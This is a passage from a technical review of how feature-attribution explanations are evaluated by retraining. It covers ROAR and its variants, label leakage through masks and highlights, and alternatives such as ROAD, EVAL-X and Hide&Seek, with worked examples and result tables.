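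### Remove and retrain

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced this method for images and named it ROAR, for "RemOve And Retrain":

1. Train a network and use an attribution method to score every pixel in every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-scoring 10% of pixels in each image with the average colour. Make further copies of the dataset with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% replaced.
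3. Train five new networks from scratch on each copy, and measure their accuracy on test images altered in the same way.
4. Do the same with randomly chosen pixels. A good ranking should lower accuracy more than random removal does.

Hooker and colleagues tested 18 attribution methods on three collections of photographs. On intact ImageNet photographs, the network was 76.7% accurate. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels, accuracy fell to 0.5%, but new networks trained on such images reached 63.5%. Most of the original drop therefore came from the unfamiliar look of the images rather than from lost information.

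They also ran the opposite test, which keeps the top-ranked pixels and replaces the rest. The table shows the accuracy of ImageNet networks retrained on images that kept only a tenth of their pixels. ROAR leaves the bottom tenth when it removes the top 90%.

| Ranking | Top tenth kept | Bottom tenth kept |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.6% | 63.5% |
| Edge detector | 65.8% | 65.9% |
| Gradient | 67.6% | 66.8% |
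| Integrated Gradients | 70.4% | 68.2% |
| VarGrad | 53.4% | 10.4% |

The gradient measures how strongly the output reacts to a tiny change in a pixel, and VarGrad measures how much that gradient varies across noisy copies of the image. By ROAR's standard, the gradient and Integrated Gradients are worse than random, because the pixels they rank lowest support higher accuracy than random ones. VarGrad is by far the best, yet its top tenth of pixels is less useful to a new network than a random tenth, which is odd for a ranking meant to find the evidence.

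### Why accuracy can stay high

Hooker and colleagues suggest that if accuracy doesn't fall after removal, the removed inputs may have been useless to the model, or other inputs may contain the same information.

Suppose a dataset consists of ten-word reviews, half of them positive. Each review starts with a one-word verdict, ends with another that always agrees with it, and has eight neutral words in between. A model has learned to read only the opening verdict, so a perfect explanation gives that word all the importance. If the experimenter masks the opening verdict in every review and trains a new model, that model learns to read the closing verdict and is still always right. The explanation was correct, and accuracy stayed high because the closing verdict repeats the information in the opening one.

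The next table shows how accuracy would change as more words are removed, assuming that each new model uses any verdict left in the text and otherwise guesses. Words with equal importance are removed in random order.

| Order of removal | 1 word | 2 words | 5 words | 9 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect explanation, computed once | 100% | 94% | 78% | 56% |
| Perfect explanation, recomputed after each word | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
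| Random words | 100% | 99% | 89% | 60% |
| Neutral words first | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Sarpong and Commey write that removing the features a faithful attribution ranks highest should lower accuracy substantially more than random removal. This is not true when the data contains duplicate features. In that case, after one word is removed and the model is retrained, the perfect explanation and the worst possible one give the same result.

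Hooker and colleagues suggest measuring accuracy at several removal levels, because accuracy should drop sharply once all the duplicates in a group are gone. In their artificial data, only four of 16 features carried the signal. With the worst ranking, accuracy stayed flat until 75% of the features had been removed and then fell. But a sharp drop appears only if the ranking places the duplicates next to each other. In the ten-word reviews, the closing verdict has no importance for the original model, so it is removed at a different point in each text and the curve falls gradually.

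### Neighbouring pixels as duplicates

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to look alike, so removing scattered pixels leaves a similar neighbour for almost every missing one. Removing a solid block takes the neighbours too. Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, measured the difference on a set of bird photographs. They removed 90% of each image, without regard to which pixels the model used, and retrained networks on the result. Accuracy was 61.95% when the removed pixels were scattered at random and 5.33% when they formed a random rectangle.

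A ranking can therefore get a better ROAR result just by selecting pixels in clumps. Song and colleagues blurred importance maps with a standard filter. The filter uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the model. Blurring still lowered the retrained accuracy, which counts as an improvement, in 76 of 81 comparisons. It had the same effect in 78 of 81 comparisons with ROAD, which fills in removed pixels from their neighbours. Some of the differences were small.

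This probably explains part of VarGrad's odd result. Hooker and colleagues noticed that it tended to remove whole objects, while the weaker methods removed pixels spread over the image. A tenth of an image's pixels also span less of the scene when clustered than when scattered, which may be why VarGrad did badly when its top pixels were kept.

Researchers still rank new methods by ROAR. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that removing half the pixels in the order its method ranked them lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 30%, much lower than with the other methods, and concludes that its method identifies the important features most accurately. That conclusion needs a comparison with equally blurred maps. Song and colleagues tested only images, so the size of this bias for text is unknown.

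### Recomputing importance after each removal

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) introduced Recursive ROAR, a version of ROAR that handles duplicates, in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*. It masks the top 10% of tokens, trains a new model on the masked texts and recomputes the importance scores with that model. It then masks another 10% and repeats until every token is masked. In the ten-word reviews, the second model relies on the closing verdict, so the new scores identify it, and masking it reduces accuracy to 50%.

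To summarise a curve in one number, they compare areas:

> score = (area between the random curve and the method's curve) / (area between the random curve and the accuracy with everything masked)

A score of 0 means no better than random removal. When words are removed one at a time from the ten-word reviews, the same perfect explanation scores about 20% if it is computed once and 78% if it is recomputed. Removing neutral words first scores −39%.

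Madsen and colleagues first checked the method on the artificial data with 16 features, using a linear model's weights as importance scores. Recomputing the weights gave exactly the ideal curve, but computing them only once did not. They then tested four importance measures, with an LSTM and with RoBERTa, on eight datasets: two sets of film reviews, two sets of hospital records, SNLI's sentence pairs and three artificial question-answering tasks. The table gives the recursive scores for three of these datasets.

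| Dataset and model | Attention | Gradient | Input times gradient | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes records, LSTM | 66.5% | 57.4% | 33.7% | 11.4% |
| Diabetes records, RoBERTa | Not tested | 57.9% | 53.4% | 26.1% |
| IMDb reviews, LSTM | 29.8% | 3.1% | 28.4% | 32.5% |
| IMDb reviews, RoBERTa | Not tested | 25.4% | 16.9% | 35.1% |
| SNLI, LSTM | 36.5% | 18.7% | −10.7% | −13.9% |
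| SNLI, RoBERTa | Not tested | 50.7% | 41.0% | 56.7% |

No measure was best everywhere. On SNLI, Integrated Gradients was the worst choice for the LSTM and the best for RoBERTa.

Duplicates can hide a measure's advantage over random removal. The diabetes records average more than 2,000 tokens and contain a lot of repetition. With ordinary ROAR, none of the three measures tested on RoBERTa did better than random removal on these records, but with recomputed scores all three did. Hooker and colleagues had recommended recomputing for simple rules that ignore some of their inputs, such as "A or D", and thought it unnecessary for deep networks, which can use every input. That may be true for the photographs they used, but the diabetes records are a counterexample for long texts.

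Removing 10% of the tokens at a time can still miss duplicates. In the ten-word reviews, removing two words per step delays the drop to 50% until four words are gone, because one of the two words removed at each step is neutral. On the diabetes records, RoBERTa's F1 score was 65% after masking about 51 tokens at once with Integrated Gradients. It was 55% after masking only ten tokens, one at a time, and recomputing the importance scores after each.

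Recursion also can't remove evidence from a part of the input that the experimenter never masks. For SNLI, Madsen and colleagues masked words in only one of the two sentences. With that sentence fully masked, RoBERTa was still right 71% of the time, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common class.

The procedure takes a lot of computation. Ten removal levels and five random starts require up to fifty models for each measure and dataset, and each model can be trained only after the previous one's importance scores are computed. Integrated Gradients, which needs 50 gradient calculations per text, used about two thirds of the total computing time, and SHAP would have been too slow.

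After the first step, the importance scores describe new models instead of the original one. As Madsen and colleagues acknowledge, Recursive ROAR therefore evaluates an attribution method for a type of model, not the explanations of one deployed classifier. It also doesn't work for human highlights unless annotators highlight the shortened texts again. In their later work on models trained with masked text, Madsen and colleagues run the same recursive removal on a single model. This avoids retraining, but it no longer shows what a new model could learn from the remaining words.

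### Residual information and negative scores

*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) examines why ROAR ranks well-founded attribution methods below random. Accuracy after removal is low only if the explanation finds everything in the data that predicts the label, but an explanation describes what one model uses, which may be less. Cai and colleagues call the usable evidence left after removal "residual information". It can remain because the model was poorly trained, because the data contain duplicates, or because of the sign of the importance scores.

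The sign matters because ROAR removes the highest-scoring features first, so features with strongly negative scores remain. Suppose a classifier sorts news reports into law and tennis, and "court" occurs in 60 of 100 law reports and 40 of 100 tennis reports. The word is evidence for law, so it has a positive score in law reports and a negative one in tennis reports. ROAR therefore deletes it only from the law reports. Before the deletion, a model that looked only for "court" could classify 60% of the reports correctly. After it, the word occurs only in tennis reports, and such a model could classify 70% correctly.

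Cai and colleagues prove that a shared feature becomes more informative in this way, but their proof uses an approximation and assumes that the feature is more common than the class. The effect can be weaker for rarer features. If "court" occurred in only 10 of the tennis reports, deleting it from the law reports would lower the accuracy from 75% to 55%, while deleting it everywhere would lower it to 50%.

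Negative scores can also fall on the object that the network is supposed to recognise. Suppose a network gives "cat" and "dog" a probability of 0.5 each, and adding one more patch of the image raises the raw score for "cat" by 0.2 and for "dog" by 1. The probability of "cat" then falls to 0.31, so the patch gets a negative importance for "cat" even though it supports "cat". A map with negative scores on the cat is therefore not necessarily a bad explanation.

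A simple remedy is to rank features by the size of their scores, ignoring the sign, which would remove "court" from both kinds of report. Hooker and colleagues had tried squaring the scores, which gives the same ranking. This moved the gradient, Integrated Gradients and a third basic method from worse than random to slightly better than random. The sign problem can therefore explain why these methods did worse than random, but not why they were so far behind VarGrad.

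Ranking by size doesn't solve the problem of duplicates. A duplicate that the model ignores has a score close to zero, so it still comes late in the ranking.

### Keeping the top-ranked features

Cai and colleagues prefer the opposite test, keep-and-retrain, which trains a new model on the top-ranked features alone. If the explanation is good, the new model should have high accuracy. The explanation doesn't have to find every copy of the evidence, because the model needs only one.

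Hooker and colleagues dismissed the test of retraining a model on only the highlighted parts of the input, because most methods got similar results. Cai and colleagues reply that the comparison was unfair because it mixed methods that give signed scores with methods that don't. In their own experiments, keeping the highlighted parts distinguished the methods about as well as removing them did.

They also developed versions that need less computation because they adjust the existing network instead of training a new one. The version that needs the least adjusts only the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into class scores. The table shows accuracy, with a tenth of the pixels left, on three sets of small images: handwritten digits (MNIST) and photographs (CIFAR-10 and STL10). SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of an image.

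| Data | Ranking | Bottom tenth kept, full retraining | Top tenth kept, full retraining | Top tenth kept, last layer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Random | 78.6% | 78.6% | 32.9% |
| MNIST | Gradient | 88.9% | 94.4% | 59.2% |
| MNIST | SmoothGrad | 89.3% | 97.3% | 74.2% |
| MNIST | Integrated Gradients | 97.0% | 99.0% | 96.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random | 63.3% | 63.3% | 19.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Gradient | 74.1% | 72.6% | 19.8% |
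| CIFAR-10 | SmoothGrad | 84.2% | 83.5% | 23.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Integrated Gradients | 79.5% | 83.9% | 31.6% |
| STL10 | Random | 60.2% | 60.2% | 15.3% |
| STL10 | Gradient | 62.2% | 60.4% | 19.2% |
| STL10 | SmoothGrad | 65.9% | 62.7% | 19.6% |
| STL10 | Integrated Gradients | 60.7% | 72.0% | 36.3% |

The column for the bottom tenth shows ordinary ROAR, where lower is better, and every method does worse than random. In both tests that keep the top tenth, Integrated Gradients comes first on all three datasets. Cai and colleagues had expected this from the method's theory and treat the agreement as support for tests that keep the top tenth. That argument is partly circular, because such a test is meant to check whether the theory holds in practice. On CIFAR-10 with full retraining, Integrated Gradients' lead over SmoothGrad is also smaller than the variation between runs.

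As a more independent check, they propose that future work test whether the top-ranked features give higher accuracy than the bottom-ranked ones. Integrated Gradients passes on all three datasets, while the gradient and SmoothGrad pass only on MNIST. Even for Integrated Gradients on MNIST, the bottom-ranked tenth of pixels gives 97.0% accuracy, so a network can recognise most digits from either the top-ranked or the bottom-ranked pixels. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the positions of missing pixels are an additional cue, so part of that accuracy may come from the mask.

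### What retraining only the last layer gains and loses

Cai and colleagues estimate that their retraining is 100 times faster, because they use a tenth of the training images for a tenth of the usual number of passes. They actually used ten passes for each dataset, compared with 30 for MNIST, 80 for CIFAR-10 and 300 for STL10, so the network processes 30, 80 and 300 times fewer training images, respectively. They also save time by computing explanations for only a tenth of the training set.

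This makes tests on large networks practical. Cai and colleagues compared keeping pixels with removing them on ImageNet, using ResNet-50 and the more recent Swin Transformer. The table shows accuracy after they removed 40% of the pixels, either those with the lowest scores or those with the largest absolute scores.

| Ranking | ResNet-50, lowest removed | ResNet-50, largest removed | Swin, lowest removed | Swin, largest removed |
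|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 43.3% | 43.3% | 51.6% | 51.6% |
| SmoothGrad | 34.0% | 22.6% | 43.8% | 29.8% |
| Integrated Gradients | 51.9% | 25.7% | 57.4% | 54.9% |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients | 57.6% | 22.3% | 69.3% | 38.5% |

Removing the features that a good ranking scores lowest should give a higher figure than random removal, and removing those it scores highest should give a lower one. Integrated Gradients meets both conditions for ResNet-50 but fails the removal test for Swin. One explanation from Cai and colleagues is that its scores can cancel out. For the function (x₁ − x₂)², it gives both features a score of 0 at the point (1, 1) when the blank input is (0, 0), although both affect the output. Adding noise along the path from the blank input to the actual one reduces the cancellation, and the smoothed version passes all four tests.

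Restricting the retraining brings back some of the problem that ROAR was meant to solve. When a random tenth of the pixels is kept, accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 63.3% after full retraining but only 19.1% when only the last layer is retrained. The pixels contain the same evidence in both cases, so the difference comes from the frozen layers, which can't extract that evidence from such sparse images. The accuracies can rank explanations, but they no longer measure how much evidence is left.

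The restriction also changes what we can learn about duplicates from the test. In the earlier example of ten-word reviews, the model reads only the opening verdict, and we now assume that its frozen layers pass on nothing about the closing one. The table compares a correct explanation, which marks the opening verdict, with a wrong one, which marks the closing verdict.

| Test | Opening verdict marked (correct) | Closing verdict marked (wrong) |
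|---|---|---|
| Remove the marked word, retrain fully | 100% | 100% |
| Keep only the marked word, retrain fully | 100% | 100% |
| Remove the marked word, retrain the last layer | 50% | 100% |
| Keep only the marked word, retrain the last layer | 100% | 50% |

With full retraining, neither removing nor keeping the highlighted text distinguishes the correct explanation from the wrong one, because a new model can learn from either verdict. Keep-and-retrain does not penalise the correct explanation, but it scores the wrong one just as highly. Retraining only the last layer does distinguish them, because the frozen layers still do not use the closing verdict.

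ROAR therefore remains sensitive to duplicates, whether it ranks features by signed score or by the size of the score. Cai and colleagues expect less sensitivity when they remove features by size and retrain only the last layer. This helps when judging an explanation of one model, but it makes the test less useful for studying the data because it can no longer reveal a duplicate that the model ignores. Someone interested in redundancy can run both versions. If accuracy falls when only the last layer is retrained but recovers with full retraining, the remaining input may contain a duplicate that the original model didn't use. The drop could also occur because the frozen layers fail on unfamiliar inputs, so the experimenter should check how much accuracy falls when features are removed at random and the same layers stay frozen.

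### Combining the rationale and the complement

The most informative experiment on a human highlight is to train one new model on the highlighted text and another on the remaining text. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) builds this comparison into a system that selects its own highlights. One network predicts the label from the highlight, a second predicts it from the remaining text, and the selector learns to choose highlights that help the first network and hinder the second. Formally, the label must be more uncertain given the remaining text than given the highlight, by at least a fixed margin.

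In the table, "high" means close to full-text accuracy and "low" means close to guessing. The examples use the ten-word reviews with two verdicts. The last row uses a different task, in which the verdicts don't always agree and the label indicates whether they do.

| Rationale | Complement | Example | What the pair implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Both verdicts highlighted | The highlight contains the usable evidence, and the rest of the text doesn't repeat it |
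| High | High | Only the opening verdict highlighted | The rest of the text contains a duplicate of the highlighted evidence |
| Low | High | Only neutral words highlighted | The highlight misses the evidence |
| Low | Low | Only the opening verdict highlighted, label depends on agreement | The model needs words from both parts together |

Each implication holds only for models like the ones trained. If both accuracies are low, this can indicate dependency only if the full-text accuracy is high. Otherwise, the model may be unable to learn the task.

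High accuracy on the rationale can also be misleading. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* describes a selector that highlights the first word of every text in one class and the last word of every text in the other. A model can predict the label from the position of the highlighted word alone, while the real evidence stays in the complement. Accuracy is then high on both the rationale and the complement, even though no evidence is duplicated.

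None of the four pairs shows whether the highlight contains irrelevant or duplicate words. In the first row, for example, the two verdicts repeat each other, and highlighting three neutral words as well would not change the result. Finding such words still requires training on shortened highlights.

Real results usually fall between high and low. Suppose full-text accuracy is 90% in a task where guessing gives 50%, and the retrained models reach 88% on the rationale and 75% on the complement. The complement then contains a good deal of evidence, but most of it adds little to what the highlight already provides. Because accuracy also depends on how much text is missing, the experimenter should train a control model on texts with the same number of words removed at random.

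## Checking that the retrained model does not read the label from the mask

A model retrained on highlighted text can predict the label without using what the words mean. People highlight differently for different labels, so the number, position and choice of highlighted words can all be clues to the true label. Carton and colleagues (2021) call this extra signal label leakage.

Leakage makes a rationale look too good when the new model trains only on the highlighted text. It makes the rationale look too weak when the model trains on the remaining text, because accuracy stays high even with the evidence removed.

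### How the label gets into the highlight

The clue reaches the new model in four steps:

1. An annotator who knows the label, or has just decided on one, highlights the evidence. The label affects how much they highlight and where.
2. The experimenter deletes the rest of the text. The extract still shows how many words the annotator chose.
3. The new model trains on many such extracts and learns which lengths go with which label.
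4. Annotators highlighted the test texts in the same way, so the clue also works on texts the model has never seen.

In WikiAttack, annotators highlighted about 35% of the words in attacking comments and under 5% in harmless ones. Suppose a similar dataset has 100 comments, half of them attacks:

| | Something highlighted | Nothing highlighted |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking comments | 45 | 5 |
| Harmless comments | 5 | 45 |

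A model that checks only whether the extract is empty gets 90 of the 100 comments right. It also learns to give "harmless" a probability of 0.9 when the extract is empty, so the empty highlight looks highly informative.

An empty highlight is arguably correct for a harmless comment, since there is no attack to mark. But the highlight is empty because the annotator read the whole comment and found no attack, so the retrained model has only learned to infer the label from the annotator's judgement.

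A clue to the label in the mask doesn't guarantee a high score. WikiAttack's highlights scored poorly in the 2020 retraining experiment, perhaps because few comments had highlights. The labels and highlights also came from different people, so they may not always agree.

### Near-perfect accuracy on E-SNLI

The mask gives stronger clues to the label in E-SNLI, where annotators highlighted close to 40% of the words when the second sentence follows from the first (entailment) and 16% for neutral pairs. The average pair has about 21 words, so a typical highlight has eight words for entailment and three for neutral. Since the three classes are equally common and the overall average is 25%, annotators must have highlighted about 20% of the words, or four words, for contradictions. The length of the highlight alone therefore separates many entailments from the other two classes.

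Position helps with the rest. Camburu and colleagues showed annotators the label and set a different rule for each class:

| Label | Where annotators had to highlight |
|---|---|
| Entailment | At least one word in the first sentence |
| Contradiction | At least one word in each sentence |
| Neutral | Only in the second sentence |

They wanted these rules to put annotators in the right frame of mind and to help filter out bad answers. But Carton and colleagues kept the marker between the two sentences when they deleted words, so nothing remains before the marker in a neutral pair. A model that used only this clue would get every neutral pair right and half of the others by guessing. Its accuracy would be 67%, against 33% for guessing alone.

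These clues could explain why the adapted BERT of the 2021 study reached nearly 100% accuracy on E-SNLI rationales. Carton and colleagues say label leakage is the probable cause and point to the different instructions for each label. Two comparisons support their explanation. BERT was only 89.7% accurate on the full text, which contains every highlighted word, and the unadapted BERT, which could not have learned the annotators' habits, was only 73.9% accurate on the same rationales.

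Apart from the mask, the words in E-SNLI also contain clues to the label. Camburu and colleagues cite a network that reached 67% accuracy after reading only the second sentence. The full text contains those clues too, so they can't easily explain why the highlights did better than the full text. Carton and colleagues don't settle how much of the near-perfect score is due to leakage.

The 2020 retraining result for E-SNLI has the same weakness. Carton and colleagues say that differences in highlight length between classes probably contributed to the dataset's unusual results.

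### Separating the mask from the pixels

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, express the problem as an equation. They consider a test that removes the most important pixels from an image, fills the gaps and trains a new network on the result, as ROAR does. Let C be the class, M the mask that marks the removed pixels, and x′ the image after filling. The mutual information I(A;B) is the average amount of uncertainty about A, in bits, that disappears when we learn B. A vertical bar means "given". Then:

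> I(x′;C) = I(C;x′|M) + I(C;M) − I(C;M|x′)

The left side is the information the filled image contains about the class, which limits how accurate the new network can be. The first term on the right, the feature information, is what the remaining pixels add once the mask is known. The second, the mask information, is what the mask alone contains about the class. The last term, the mitigator, is what the mask would still add once the filled image is known.

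The total information that the mask and image give about C is I(C;M) + I(C;x′|M) if we count the mask first, and I(x′;C) + I(C;M|x′) if we count the image first. Setting these equal and rearranging gives the equation.

Rong and colleagues use the example of a network that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good explanation marks the object, so the test removes it. If the two sides are equally common and the background is uninformative, the terms are as follows, in bits:

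| Filling | Feature information | Mask information | Mitigator | Information in the filled image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey patch | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Undetectable background | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

When a grey patch replaces the removed pixels, the retrained network predicts the label perfectly from the patch. The explanation then seems to have failed, even though it marked exactly the right pixels. If the filling is undetectable, the mitigator cancels the mask information and accuracy falls to chance, as it should.

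To measure the effect on real data, Rong and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 masks without any pixel values. It reached almost 80% accuracy with the most revealing masks, compared with 85% for a network trained on full images. A separate small network learned to tell filled pixels from original ones and made almost no errors when the filling was a single colour. The mask was therefore informative about the label and easy to recover. Some of this information may come from the object's outline, which is real evidence of its class, but the test is supposed to measure the evidence in the remaining pixels.

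The same thing can happen when an experimenter masks the highlighted words in a text. If mask tokens replace the insults in WikiAttack, the tokens appear in most attacking comments and few harmless ones. A new model could then classify the comments accurately from the mask tokens alone, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that the remaining text contains duplicate insults.

Madsen and colleagues describe a subtler version, in which masking "bad" only in negative reviews makes any remaining "bad" a sign of a positive review. They suspect such leakage in one of their artificial question-answering tasks, where RoBERTa's accuracy rose slightly when 60% of the tokens were masked. A retraining curve that rises as more text is masked is a warning sign that a single summary score would hide. They add that leakage can make an importance measure look less faithful in their test, but not more.

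### ROAD

To make the mask harder to detect, Rong and colleagues fill each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours. The four direct neighbours each get a weight of 1/6, and the four diagonal ones 1/12. Neighbours may be missing too, so the method solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network can't learn to recognise a perfect average.

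They compared eight attribution methods by removing either the most or the least important pixels first. A consistent test should rank the methods similarly in both orders. The table shows the rank correlations, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship.

| Rankings compared | Single colour | Neighbour average |
|---|---|---|
| Most against least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
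| Most against least important first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With against without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With against without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Better filling raised the agreement between the two removal orders from about zero to about 0.6. Rong and colleagues concluded from the last two rows that retraining is no longer necessary. They call the version without retraining ROAD, for "RemOve And Debias". Evaluating one attribution method took 33 seconds with ROAD and 3,903 seconds with ROAR.

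That conclusion holds for ranking attribution methods, but not for finding redundancy, because only retraining can reveal a duplicate that the original network ignores.

Agreement between removal orders also doesn't prove that a ranking is right, because both orders could share a bias, such as the advantage that Song and colleagues found for blurred maps. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* uses ROAD as a check against leakage, and its method gets the best overall score on three ImageNet classifiers. This makes leakage through the mask a less likely reason for the method's success, but smoother maps could still have given it an advantage.

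Rong and colleagues acknowledge that some inconsistencies remain. They add that perfect agreement may not be desirable, because one method may be especially good at finding irrelevant pixels and another at finding important ones.

### Choosing words with the label in view

Hiding the mask doesn't remove every clue, because the choice of words can favour the true label by leaving out evidence against it. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, give the example of a hospital note with the phrase "denies chest pain". The full note might imply a 55% chance that the patient will return to hospital. If the highlight omits "denies", the chance may appear to be 80%.

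They prove that a highlight chosen with knowledge of the true label can make that label more predictable than the full input does. Their proof uses an input with two features. The first is a random number between 0 and 1, and the second is always 0.5. The probability that the label is 1 is the average of the two features. The explanation may show only one feature, and it shows the first only if that number favours the true label.

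Suppose the first feature is 0.2, so the label is 1 with a probability of 0.35:

| True label | How often | Feature shown | Probability of true label, full input | Probability of true label, shown feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | Second | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 65% | First | 0.65 | 0.65 |

When the label is 1, the explanation hides the evidence against it, and the constant second feature leaves the probability at 0.5. When the label is 0, nothing changes. The true label's probability is therefore never lower than it is with the full input, and it is sometimes higher. Its geometric mean over all values of the first feature rises from 0.52 to 0.58.

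On average, a highlight chosen without the label can't add information about the label, because it depends only on the text. There is still a risk for single texts. Jethani and colleagues also prove that a highlight chosen to support the model's predicted label can make that prediction look more certain than it is. This is one way a rationale can produce higher confidence than the full text.

### Leakage or a cleaner text

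The result about highlights chosen without the label assumes a perfect predictor. With limited training data, removing distracting text can help a real model even if the mask doesn't reveal the label. In a training set of 200 reviews, for example, "Tuesday" might appear by chance in three negative reviews and no positive ones. A model trained on the full reviews could learn to treat the word as a sign of a negative review, and training on highlights that leave it out would prevent this.

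Jethani and colleagues had to separate these explanations in their experiments on heart recordings, retinal photographs and hospital notes. Many of the methods that used the true label did better with a subset of the input than with all of it. In some cases, two methods that ignored the label also did slightly better with a subset. Because the theory rules out leakage for those two, their gains indicate the size of the modelling error. These gains were smaller than those of the methods that used the label, so Jethani and colleagues conclude that leakage was the main cause of the larger gains.

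Human rationales are closer to the methods that use the label, because annotators either see the label, as in e-SNLI, or usually infer it. Even a highlight made without the label can reveal which label the annotator inferred, and a model that understands the text less well than a person does can use that information to improve its predictions.

On MultiRC, the mask is less likely to reveal the label, because the sentences needed to answer a question should be the same whether the proposed answer is true or false. BERT also gained six points on these rationales without being trained on them, so it could not have learned to predict the label from their length or position. The gain more plausibly comes from removing distracting text.

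An experimenter can separate the two effects in another dataset by training a second model to imitate the annotators' highlighting from the text alone, and then using its highlights instead of theirs. In the 2021 study, a system of this kind that hid all the unhighlighted text was 87.8% accurate on E-SNLI, compared with nearly 100% for an adapted model given the human highlights. The 12-point gap doesn't measure leakage alone, because the imitating model also makes mistakes.

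Repeating the experiment with more training data also helps. Chance associations such as the one with "Tuesday" become rarer as the dataset grows, so a gain from removing them should shrink. A gain from leakage should persist because the annotators' habits stay the same.

### A classifier that sees only the mask

The most direct control is to replace every highlighted word with the same neutral symbol and train a classifier on the result. The classifier's input should contain the same information about the mask as the retrained model's input. If the experimenter deleted the unhighlighted words, the classifier's input is a row of symbols and any marker between sentences. If the experimenter masked them, the input is the full pattern of highlighted and unhighlighted positions.

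If accuracy is close to the share of the most common class, length and position reveal little about the label. High accuracy shows that they help predict the label, but not that the retrained model used them. Madsen and colleagues ran a related check by masking every token, which leaves only the length of the text. On IMDb, both networks had an F1 score, averaged over the two classes, of 33%, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common class, so text length did not help.

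Written explanations can also reveal the label. Camburu and colleagues trained a network on E-SNLI's written explanations alone, and it predicted the label correctly 96.83% of the time. *RORA* (2024) looks for this problem by training a small model on the explanations and using Integrated Gradients to find the words its predictions depend on. The assumption is that a small model can't learn to reason about the task, so it has to rely on shortcuts.

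### Equal lengths and shuffled masks

An experimenter can remove the length clue by giving every text the same number of highlighted words, cutting longer highlights at random and adding random words to shorter ones. For E-SNLI, the number should be the same in each sentence, or the position clue will remain. This removes some real evidence, so the fair comparison is with random highlights of the same fixed length.

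Random extracts that match each rationale's length are not enough, because they keep the length clue and a new model may do well on them even if the words are useless. *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* (2022) also controlled for length in a study where people guessed a model's label from highlights covering 10% to 50% of a review. It compared these highlights with random ones of the same length and hid the other words behind gaps of random length, so that participants couldn't work out how long the review was.

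Shuffling the masks shows how much the pattern of highlighting matters. Each text gets the mask of another text, stretched or shortened to fit. The experimenter does this once among texts with the same label and once among all texts, and trains a new model each time. The accuracies below are invented, for a task with two equally common classes:

| Mask | Pattern typical of the label | Chosen for this text | Accuracy |
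|---|---|---|---|
| The text's own | Yes | Yes | 96% |
| From a text with the same label | Yes | No | 80% |
| From any text | No | No | 55% |

The second and third models both receive more or less arbitrary words, so the 25-point difference between them must come mostly from the length and position of the highlights. The 16-point difference between the first two comes from highlighting the right words for each text, though part of it may still come from the clue that highlights give by leaving out contrary evidence.

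### An evaluator that never trains on the highlights

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) introduces EVAL-X, a test that trains one evaluator on randomly chosen subsets of the input, rather than retraining on highlights, and uses that evaluator to judge every explanation. Because the random choice doesn't depend on the label, the evaluator can't learn to read the label from which parts of the input are shown.

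The evaluator, EVAL-X, can still fail to detect a biased choice of words. Hsia and colleagues built fake explanations for film reviews by choosing words that occur much more often with the label they wanted to convey. With ten words per review, EVAL-X predicted the intended label 83.7% of the time. This was above the cut-off for detecting fake explanations, so they passed as genuine.

Puli et al. (2024), in *Explanations That Reveal All Through the Definition of Encoding*, prove that this is a general weakness. EVAL-X, ROAR and FRESH (which trains a classifier on the highlighted text alone) do not reliably rank honest explanations above those that encode the label. Puli et al. define an explanation as encoding if it has predictive power beyond what the highlighted values provide. Their own score, STRIPE-X, ranks the two kinds correctly. When they used it to test a language model's explanations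 of the sentiment of texts, the explanations encoded the label even though the prompt included an instruction to avoid this.

### Filling the gaps with realistic values

The remaining control is to replace the hidden parts with values that look real. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) studies systems in which one network selects the important features and a second predicts the label from them. In one example, a shop sells ice cream only when the temperature is at least 25°C. The first network can hide the temperature on every warm day by setting it to zero, and the second learns that zero means "warm". The predictions are right, but the temperature appears unimportant on those days.

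Ellinson and colleagues argue that the mask can't leak the label if the filled inputs follow the same distribution as the original ones, because the second network can't distinguish replaced values from original ones. This requires drawing the hidden values from their distribution given the visible ones, which is hard to model. *Hide&Seek* therefore draws each value independently from that feature's overall distribution. A network could still exploit unlikely combinations of values, but it would first have to learn which combinations are normal. Ellinson and colleagues found no leakage in their experiments, even with highly correlated features.

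Independent draws work less well for text, because a sentence with random words in its gaps is easy to recognise. A language model can fill the gaps more naturally, but its replacements may restore the missing evidence.

The argument also assumes that whoever selects the features doesn't know the label. Suppose a feature with two equally common values matches the label in 60% of texts. An annotator who knows the label highlights the feature only when it matches, and the experimenter replaces it with a random value in the other 40%. Half of these replacements match by chance, so the feature now matches the label in 80% of texts. Both values are still equally common, so the filled inputs look exactly like the originals, but a model retrained on them would be 20 points more accurate.
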